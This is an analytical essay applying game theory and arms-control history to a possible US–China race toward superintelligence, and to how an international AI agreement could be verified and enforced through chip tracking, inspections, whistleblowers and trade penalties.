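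Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. For n teams with enmity e, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. When µ is 1, two teams with enmity 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of the races end in disaster. If their enmity is only 0.5, they take every precaution. Five teams with enmity 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

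Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every version of the model, and adding teams usually increases it. But when each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks. If capability also matters a good deal in deciding the winner, adding teams can make the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

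The most surprising finding in "Racing to the Precipice" is that knowing more can make teams take more risk. Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. When they know every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.7 ahead accepts a 30% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk.

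The model explains well why competitors who all fear a disaster may still cut corners on safety. It is less useful for judging a treaty, because its teams choose only once and can't watch each other, respond to each other's choices or agree to stop.

### Two states and two beliefs about the danger

A simpler example, with invented numbers, allows for an agreement. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a catastrophe at 0. A state that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is p, which is higher than q because each pushes the other to take risks. If both hold back, AI arrives safely and each has an even chance of being first, so the outcome is worth 1 − e/2 to each.

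Let e be 0.8, so each state strongly dislikes the idea of the other winning. The table shows how much one state values each outcome under two beliefs about the danger.

| Outcome for one state | Formula | q = 0.1, p = 0.3 | q = 0.5, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 1 − q | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both hold back | 1 − e/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both race | (1 − p)(1 − e/2) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| It holds back alone | (1 − q)(1 − e) | 0.18 | 0.1 |

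With the lower risks, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether the other holds back (0.9 against 0.6) or races (0.42 against 0.18). Both therefore race and get 0.42, although each would get 0.6 if both held back. With the higher risks, they are in a stag hunt. A state that expects the other to hold back now prefers to do the same, because holding back gives it 0.6 and racing gives it 0.5, but a state that expects the other to race still prefers to race.

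Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back when 1 − e/2 is at least 1 − q, or in other words when

q ≥ e/2

With enmity at 0.8, a state will hold back only if it believes that racing alone carries at least a 40% risk of catastrophe, but with enmity at 0.2, a 10% risk is enough. Governments with very different values can therefore restrain themselves if they think the danger is great, while fairly friendly ones may race if they think it is small. Convincing a government that AI is dangerous can restrain it just as reconciling it with its rival can, and may be much easier.

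Enmity in this sense also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. It is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a catastrophe, with both losses measured from one's own safe win. A government might dread living in a world dominated by its rival but think human extinction ten times worse. Its enmity would be 0.1, and it should hold back alongside its rival if racing while its rival held back carried a 5% risk of catastrophe. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as extinction has an enmity of 1, and the risk would have to reach 50% before it should hold back.

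Each government must meet the condition by its own estimates. If Beijing thought the risk of racing alone was 50% and Washington thought it was 10%, Washington would still want to race. President Trump's remark in Shenzhen that superintelligence was "almost completely good" suggests a low estimate, at least in public.

Even when both states meet the condition, they may race because they don't trust each other. In the stag hunt above, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the other will. Below that, the risk of holding back alone outweighs the possible gain from joint restraint.

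*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model in which a racing state accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe and its chance of winning depends on its lead. Winning is worth 1, and losing a winner-takes-all race is worth 0. Under their formulas, if two evenly matched states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a joint pause becomes stable once a catastrophe is worth about −1.6. At about −9, a state would pause even if its rival kept racing. The paper presents the possibility that catastrophe is worse than losing as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but this corresponds to low enmity on the earlier scale.

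In one model of the race, closely matched states are the most likely to race. A state with a clear lead has room to pause, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing an AI race game behaved less safely when they fell behind. Laboratory players are a poor stand-in for Chinese or American leaders, but the result fits the model. It also casts some doubt on the idea that a large American lead would by itself make the race safer.

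Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' interests than people assume, because concern about AI is rising. Much of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so official concern has not risen steadily.

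### How likely a cheat must be to get caught

An agreement can help even in the prisoner's dilemma if each state can detect cheating and respond. Return to the lower risks, and suppose that both states have promised to hold back. A state that secretly races gets 0.9 if nobody notices. If the other notices in time, it races too, and the cheat gets only 0.42. Let d be the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if

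0.42d + 0.9(1 − d) ≤ 0.6

which requires d to be at least 0.3/0.48, or 0.625. If each government has at least a 62.5% chance of catching the other in time, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each prefers to keep it as long as the other does. With enmity at 0.5, a 40% chance would be enough, and with enmity at 1 it would have to be about 73%. States with more opposed values therefore need better inspections, but not perfect ones.

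Penalties lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If other countries imposed sanctions that reduced a detected cheat's payoff by a further 0.2, a 44% chance would be enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws the same lesson from years of work against money laundering. She argues that perfect verification is impossible, so an agreement should aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that states choose to comply.

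This calculation depends on detecting cheating in time. If Washington learned of a secret Chinese project only after it had succeeded, the threat to resume racing would be empty. Fast progress makes such late discovery more likely, and it also weakens the usual reason rivals cooperate. States that deal with each other year after year can normally punish cheating later, which gives each a reason to behave now.

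Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that this works less well for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. AGI arrives only once, and in their model its arrival ends the game. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the two states can expect nine more years of ordinary benefits from cooperation first. If the chance is 50%, they can expect only one more year, so the prize for winning matters much more.

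### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger is a problem for supporters of inspections, because inspectors may reveal how close the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the effect of information depends on how decisive the race is. Its model keeps most of the earlier one but allows for luck, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. In a highly decisive race, a small advantage almost guarantees victory, and if enmity is high, states that can see each other's capabilities take greater risks than states that know only their own. In a less decisive race, openness is safer, because states far apart in capability compete less and states close together gain less by neglecting safety.

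Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted about them. The United States quickly built its own, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed everyone that the Soviets had a working satellite, and the Americans hurried to catch up. These cases help explain the theory but hardly test it, since there is only one for each combination of openness and distance between the rivals.

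It is unclear which kind of race AI most resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race is probably decisive when states expect rapid progress and feel sure they know how to achieve it, as the Americans did with the atomic bomb by 1942. Many AI companies now have similar expectations and confidence about superintelligence, so knowing exactly how far a rival has progressed could do harm.

The case for openness is stronger when states can respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of safety. When the danger is low, the firms race. At moderate levels, they may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. If firms can hide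 new capabilities before releasing them, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about poor monitoring. When the danger is high compared with profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals do too. If they cannot properly see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way first.

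In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cannot respond to a rival's restraint, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how hard to race. In the later models, a team can also use information to confirm that its rival has stopped. An inspection system should therefore reveal whether a state is keeping within the limits, but as little as possible about how close that state would be to winning if it left the agreement.

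### Promises that a shift in power would undo

Besides choosing whether to race, the states could bargain over the result, for example by agreeing that whoever builds superintelligence first will share the benefits. This would lower enmity, since losing would be less bad, but only if the loser believed the promise.

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and they could agree beforehand on the division it would probably produce. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A bargain that suits both states today may fail if one of them expects to become much stronger, because nothing will make that state keep it later.

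Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from a war, and an equal division would be better for both. But next year one of them will have an AI that gives it a 90% chance of winning. War would then be worth 80 to the stronger state and nothing to the weaker one, so the stronger could insist on at least 80. The weaker state can therefore expect at most 20 from a lasting peace made next year, but 40 from fighting now. The rising state would promise to keep an equal division forever, but its rival has no reason to believe that promise.

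Fast AI progress makes the problem worse. A larger shift in power increases the temptation to break old promises, and a quicker shift gives the declining state less time to adjust or find allies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

Amodei's "entente" strategy, in which democracies would first win a decisive lead and then offer their adversaries a share of AI's benefits, has a weakness for the same reason. China would have to trust the offer when it could no longer enforce it. A joint halt has an advantage here because neither state becomes strong enough to ignore the other. But a temporary halt only postpones the problem if one side will have far more chips when it ends, so China would probably want to settle the future of American chip controls before agreeing to one.

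### Whether the danger of war favours restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prospect of a sudden shift in power is a reason not to race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the usual assumptions of those who support racing, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. An AI able to defeat any army would also be exceptionally dangerous if people lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow democracy at home.

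Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

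This conclusion depends heavily on their figures. A government that expected to control its AI and avoid a war might value racing alone at 12 rather than 2, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman accept that America would go ahead if it were 90% confident of controlling superintelligence and saw a 20% chance that China would otherwise build it. So the race is a stag hunt only if leaders believe that trying to get a military advantage is very dangerous.

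The risk of war can still change the result for leaders who aren't worried about losing control of AI. In the earlier example, a lone racer faced a 10% risk. If its project also had a 35% chance of provoking a catastrophic war, its total risk would rise to about 41%, just above the 40% at which joint restraint becomes stable.

Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power that far. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state disarm another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could add decoys or hide more weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against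 invasion by far richer countries. By the same reasoning, an AI-driven economic boom would not let either the United States or China conquer the other.

If Fearon is right, losing the race would be less terrible than many people fear, so governments would have less reason to race or to attack a rival that was winning. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, stresses that expectations about AGI may matter as much as its real capabilities, so a government might strike first because it wrongly feared that its nuclear weapons would soon be useless.

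### Whether China is racing at all

The race models all assume the competitors want the same prize. Some people think that China is not trying to build superintelligence first, and that Americans are mostly racing against themselves. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh titled his 2026 chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction". Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on using AI widely. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 fits this description, since its main targets are for adoption across the economy.

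Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying to build advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues. DeepSeek has said for years that it aims to build AGI. Chinese companies have also stayed within months of the American frontier, which they could hardly have done without trying.

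Chinese companies are clearly competing to build very capable models, but there is much less public evidence that the Communist Party has decided to race for superintelligence. A chief executive's roadmap is partly written for investors and doesn't show what the Party has decided. A government can also benefit from AI without being first. If China can copy American methods within a few months and spread them through its factories faster than the United States does, it may lose little by coming second.

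Whether better information could prevent a race depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a false belief that China is racing could start a race by itself, and reliable information about China's plans might be enough to prevent it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would want to race even if it knew that China was holding back, so the claim that China was racing would be an excuse. China would then have good reason to race too, which would make the claim true.

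The answer would also affect the bargaining over a treaty. If Beijing had no plan to build superintelligence, it would lose little by promising not to, and Washington might object to giving up a real lead in return. But the treaty would also let Washington check whether Beijing later changed its mind, which it cannot do now.

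## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

An inspector who confirms that China has stopped training large models will probably also learn how many chips China has, and perhaps what its army does with them. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would learn similar things. Governments have often turned down arms control because inspections would reveal such secrets, even when both sides wanted to spend less on weapons.

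### Why proof can weaken the side that gives it

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes two conditions that an arms control agreement must meet. The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. But inspectors must not learn anything so useful in a war or an arms race that their government would rather exploit it than keep the agreement.

Suppose that a state will cheat unless it faces at least a 60% chance of detection. If inspections with a 50% chance of detection would show its rival where to strike, no level of inspection will work. If inspections became dangerous only at 80%, any level between 60% and 80% would work. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states that could inspect each other without revealing anything else would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, and their inspections would never need to be perfect. Fear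 of cheating alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare. States can also do without inspections if their spies and satellites provide enough information.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its stores, which might have led France to stop relying on Britain's promise of protection.

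In Iraq after 1991, the security office that hid the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to that office and to Saddam's palaces. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded a country that had suspended its programmes by 1996. The case supports the theory, but the theory is hard to apply during a crisis because a government that is cheating will also cite security as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

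The theory implies that inspections are most dangerous when the forbidden thing is small, resembles civilian equipment or sits close to other secrets. All three are true of AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. AI chips are an extreme case, since the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The model's weights are in the building that inspectors would visit, and anyone who copied them would have the whole model, whereas a spy who photographs a missile still has to build one. Valuable training methods may fit in a few pages of notes, and the chips may also be running military software.

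The United States and China have different secrets to protect. In the Cold War, the United States was the more open society and tended to want inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. AI may partly reverse this pattern. Leading Chinese companies already publish most of their models' weights, so a thief could take less from them than from their American competitors. China might have more to fear from a count of its chips, which could reveal a weakness, much as an inspection of Britain's stores would have done.

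### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must establish that a country's declarations about its chips are true, that the declared uses obey the rules, that the declared chips are doing nothing else, and that the country has no undeclared chips. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the whole system offers about 30% protection.

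*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the low-tech way to locate chips requires only political will. Each government registers its chips, and inspectors visit the declared sites and compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the register. Cameras and guarded exits make it hard to remove chips. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. These inspections could begin within a year, but declaring the sites would show a potential enemy which ones to attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

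A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This reveals much less than a visit. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and a cheat who extracted the key could have another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take two to four years. American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours in which an auditor tells the camera operator where to go, and sudden requests for a buyer to send back particular chips.

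Finding undeclared chips is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could link 15.7 million to their owners, but had identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

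The table combines their description of such sites with the time each would need for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is the largest run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, and the times are based on the pace that the draft assumes.

| H100 chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | About 29 hours |
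| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Satellites can usually find the largest of these sites but probably not the other two. This estimate depends on one open study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may find more, but a site that a government tries to hide may also be harder to find than those of the ordinary companies in that sample. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Some other draft agreements set their limit at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach. A looser limit is far easier to check, but it allows far more dangerous models.

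The draft's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites is much too low to enforce by looking for buildings. Enforcing it depends on tracking chips from the factory and finding most of the existing ones when the treaty begins.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. As a last resort, inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, though cutting the power also stops every legitimate use of its chips.

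A less drastic method is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow connections between them. This would hinder the training of large models, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for the weights. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires only a little text to go in and out. Scher and Thiergart think this would be possible within a year, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. However, it could block legitimate work with images and video, and a cheat might find a way to train with less communication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the connection between a data centre and the outside world, where inspectors could record the traffic without needing a processor that both sides trust.

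If an agreement allows some training, inspectors will want to confirm that a declared run happened as described. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, together with the data, code and settings. Inspectors would choose some of the segments between copies at random, repeat them on other chips and see whether the results match. If 5% of a run's segments were false and inspectors repeated 50 of them, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one false segment. They would need only a small fraction of the original computing power.

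But repeating a segment of training requires the developer's weights and code, which it most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspecting country would supply and operate the machines, while the inspected country would control the outer room and make sure that little more than "pass" or "fail" left it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this is one to five years away. A cheat might still pass the test by inventing records of training that never took place.

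A developer could also hide training runs by misreporting repeated calculations. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer might honestly declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on chips that had performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer lied about the repetition, the difference would be enough for five runs at the draft's upper limit. Sensors that measure electricity use could make such runs harder to hide, but a government with a large budget could accept slower training to make it look like ordinary use.

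### Devices built into chips or attached to them

Chips could keep records of their own use. Many already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every model the chip trained or ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because every other method relies on evidence from outside the chip. But neither government would easily trust a chip that the other might have altered in the factory or might tamper with later. Such security features also have a discouraging record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

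A separate device beside the chip would be easier to trust. It could be a simple, fairly slow processor with a design that engineers from both countries had examined, locked with the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that only confirms location would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit, and that one able to determine what the chip was doing would take two to five years. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies they reviewed had not yet been built or stress-tested. Some of these devices could also switch a chip off, so each government would want to be sure that the other couldn't use them to shut down its economy.

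### Employees and spies

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can reveal almost any kind of violation without new technology, because large secret projects need people and some of them may talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons already have the right to interview staff.

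An engineer can also tell an inspector secrets unrelated to compliance, so the inspected government would want an official in the room. But a frightened engineer would say less in front of one. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a project with a small and loyal staff. Iraq, for example, hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 war, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

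Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites, intercept messages and recruit sources without the target government's permission. Since the 1970s, arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have forbidden each side to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other uses to check compliance. Third countries have difficulty verifying what the agencies find, and publishing the evidence can expose its source. If the United States accused China of cheating on the basis of secret evidence, other governments would have to take its word or stay out of the dispute.

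### Limits on research

Research is harder to observe than hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the draft treaty allows anyone to keep the equivalent of twice that many outside monitored sites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips as small as eight H100s.

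Some features of AI research help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Most would obey a law against it, and Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem the most promising for finding secret projects. In known companies, an AI reviewer could read all the code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if both governments trusted the reviewer. Auditors could also work at these companies permanently, as inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Monitoring data centres could help expose a secret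 team, because the team would need computing power. If it discovered a better way to train models and tried to use it in a monitored data centre, inspectors would see a technique they did not recognise.

That last check fails if the team has enough chips of its own, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. AI systems that can do research make it worse. A secret project once needed dozens of experts, any of whom might defect, but it may soon need little more than chips and a few loyal technicians. The methods that are ready now depend mostly on human witnesses, so they are likely to become less useful as AI takes over more of the work. Some of the 28 would also give governments powers they could use against their own citizens.

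### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is good evidence that rivals can limit inspections enough for both sides to accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that were hard to track by satellite, so verifying the treaty required inspectors on the ground.

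In the first round of talks, according to Coe and Vaynman, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the forbidden type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles from the same factory. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. American officials knew that some cheating might escape them, but thought they would see enough. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

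Slow connections between groups of chips, or a test that reveals only whether a developer has passed, would do roughly the same job at a data centre as the sensor did at the factory. But models are harder to monitor than missiles, which have a fixed size and have to leave through the factory gate. A model can be sent out over a cable or used without leaving the data centre. A single secret model might also matter much more than a few hidden missiles would have, since the countries in the treaty had thousands of other nuclear weapons. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States later accused Russia, based on intelligence, of testing a forbidden missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. AI inspections would have to continue for as long as countries were tempted to cheat.

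### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union hid much of its illegal weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western agencies were suspicious but understood the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

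The full Soviet programme stayed secret for about 15 years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people and had a fatal accident. This is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a secret AI project. But Soviet scientists could rarely travel, so defecting was harder for them than it would be for most AI researchers today.

Inspections might not have stopped the programme either, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

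Limits on AI research, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would be hard to check because the forbidden work needs little space and looks like legitimate science. Limits on chips would be easier to check. A laboratory can grow more bacteria from a single sample, but advanced chips have to be made in one of a few factories, which inspectors can watch.

### How much confidence is enough

In the earlier example of two racing states, a 62.5% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating. Three independent methods with a 30% chance each would together have about a 66% chance. Real methods are less independent, because a government can defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes by frightening its engineers.

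The chance of detection must be higher when cheating brings a larger advantage. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter more when nobody else has any. By the same reasoning, a very strict limit on AI would need the closest monitoring, since a hidden project could more easily get far ahead.

Stricter checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly suspected one in a thousand, they would make 12 false accusations a year. States have less reason to comply if they may face punishment anyway, so Baker and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation first, then investigating more closely or pausing the suspect chips.

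Even a system that works well at first will get weaker. If the number of chips needed for training keeps falling at the rate assumed earlier, a job that takes 10,000 chips today, which satellites could find, will almost fit in a shipping container in four years. Training spread over many sites creates a similar problem sooner, because several ordinary-looking data centres can act as one large one. Slow connections between the sites won't prevent this if they can work together while exchanging little data. But each extra site is another that inspectors could find. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

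Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a particular capability out of reach forever. They think governments can use it to oversee the most advanced systems while preparing defences against capabilities that will later become cheap to develop. The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to gain more time by restricting research that makes training cheaper, but inspectors would find those rules the hardest to check.

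## Getting states to join, stay in and enforce the rules

Inspectors may catch a state cheating, but the other parties have to make it stop, and they will act only if doing so seems to be in their interest at the time. They also have to persuade states to join. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. This is harder with many members than with two, because each can hope that the others will keep the treaty going without it.

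### Why agreements tend to be small or shallow

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies this problem with two mathematical models of treaties that protect a shared resource, such as the climate. In both models, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource. Many countries may join if full cooperation would benefit them little, but if it would benefit them a lot, either few join or the treaty requires little of them.

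A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why. Ten identical countries can each hold back from a dangerous activity. A country that holds back loses 2.5, but its restraint gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 7.5. But a country that left would gain 9, because the other nine would still do better by continuing than by giving up. Countries therefore keep leaving until only three remain, each with a net gain of 0.5. If one of these left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would gain nothing. An agreement of three is stable, but it achieves only a small part of what ten could. If each country lost 8.5 by holding back instead, the stable agreement would have nine members, but even full cooperation would give each country a net gain of only 1.5.

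This result assumes that all the countries are alike, that nobody can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefit, and that members can punish a deserter only by giving up their own restraint. It also assumes that each country's restraint adds the same amount of safety, but with AI, one careless developer might undo everyone else's efforts. A country that built dangerous systems outside the agreement would then endanger itself too, so its government would have a good reason to join if it believed in the danger. For now the main problem is between two states, but Barrett's pessimism will apply more strongly as training gets cheaper and more countries can build such systems.

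*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty must do all of three things: get states to join, get them to comply, and change their behaviour substantially. Negotiators who improve one of these often weaken another. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, Canada and Japan demanded and got more generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb. They joined, but the protocol then required less of them. Similarly, AI negotiators could raise a limit on training until the United States and China would both sign, and end up with a limit higher than any company planned to reach.

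### Penalties on outsiders

Stricter rules need harsher penalties because they make holding back more costly. In the ten-country example, a penalty of just over 1.5 on any country outside the agreement would keep all ten in. If holding back cost 8.5, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5.

The economist William Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion in 2015, when he proposed a "climate club" whose members would charge a high price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of fifteen regions, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable without the tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them.

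The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that such a penalty can work. It bans members from trading these chemicals, and products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. As of 2008, members had never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Barrett argues that other countries believed the threat because the ban would also have protected members, by stopping production from moving outside the treaty. The protocol also offered poorer countries rewards. Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion by mid-2007 to cover poorer countries' costs, and poorer countries had looser limits at first but eventually had to meet the same ones.

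Kyoto's penalty was much weaker. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. But its next target couldn't be set without its consent, so it could escape the penalty by bargaining for a looser target. If a penalty is very harsh, though, other states may not believe the threat, because carrying it out could hurt the countries that impose it or start a trade war.

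### What an AI agreement could offer and threaten

Chips suit a club of states because members can refuse to sell them to outsiders. Refusing would also protect members directly, since any chip outside monitored sites could be used for secret training. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to believe the threat to withhold chips, as with the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

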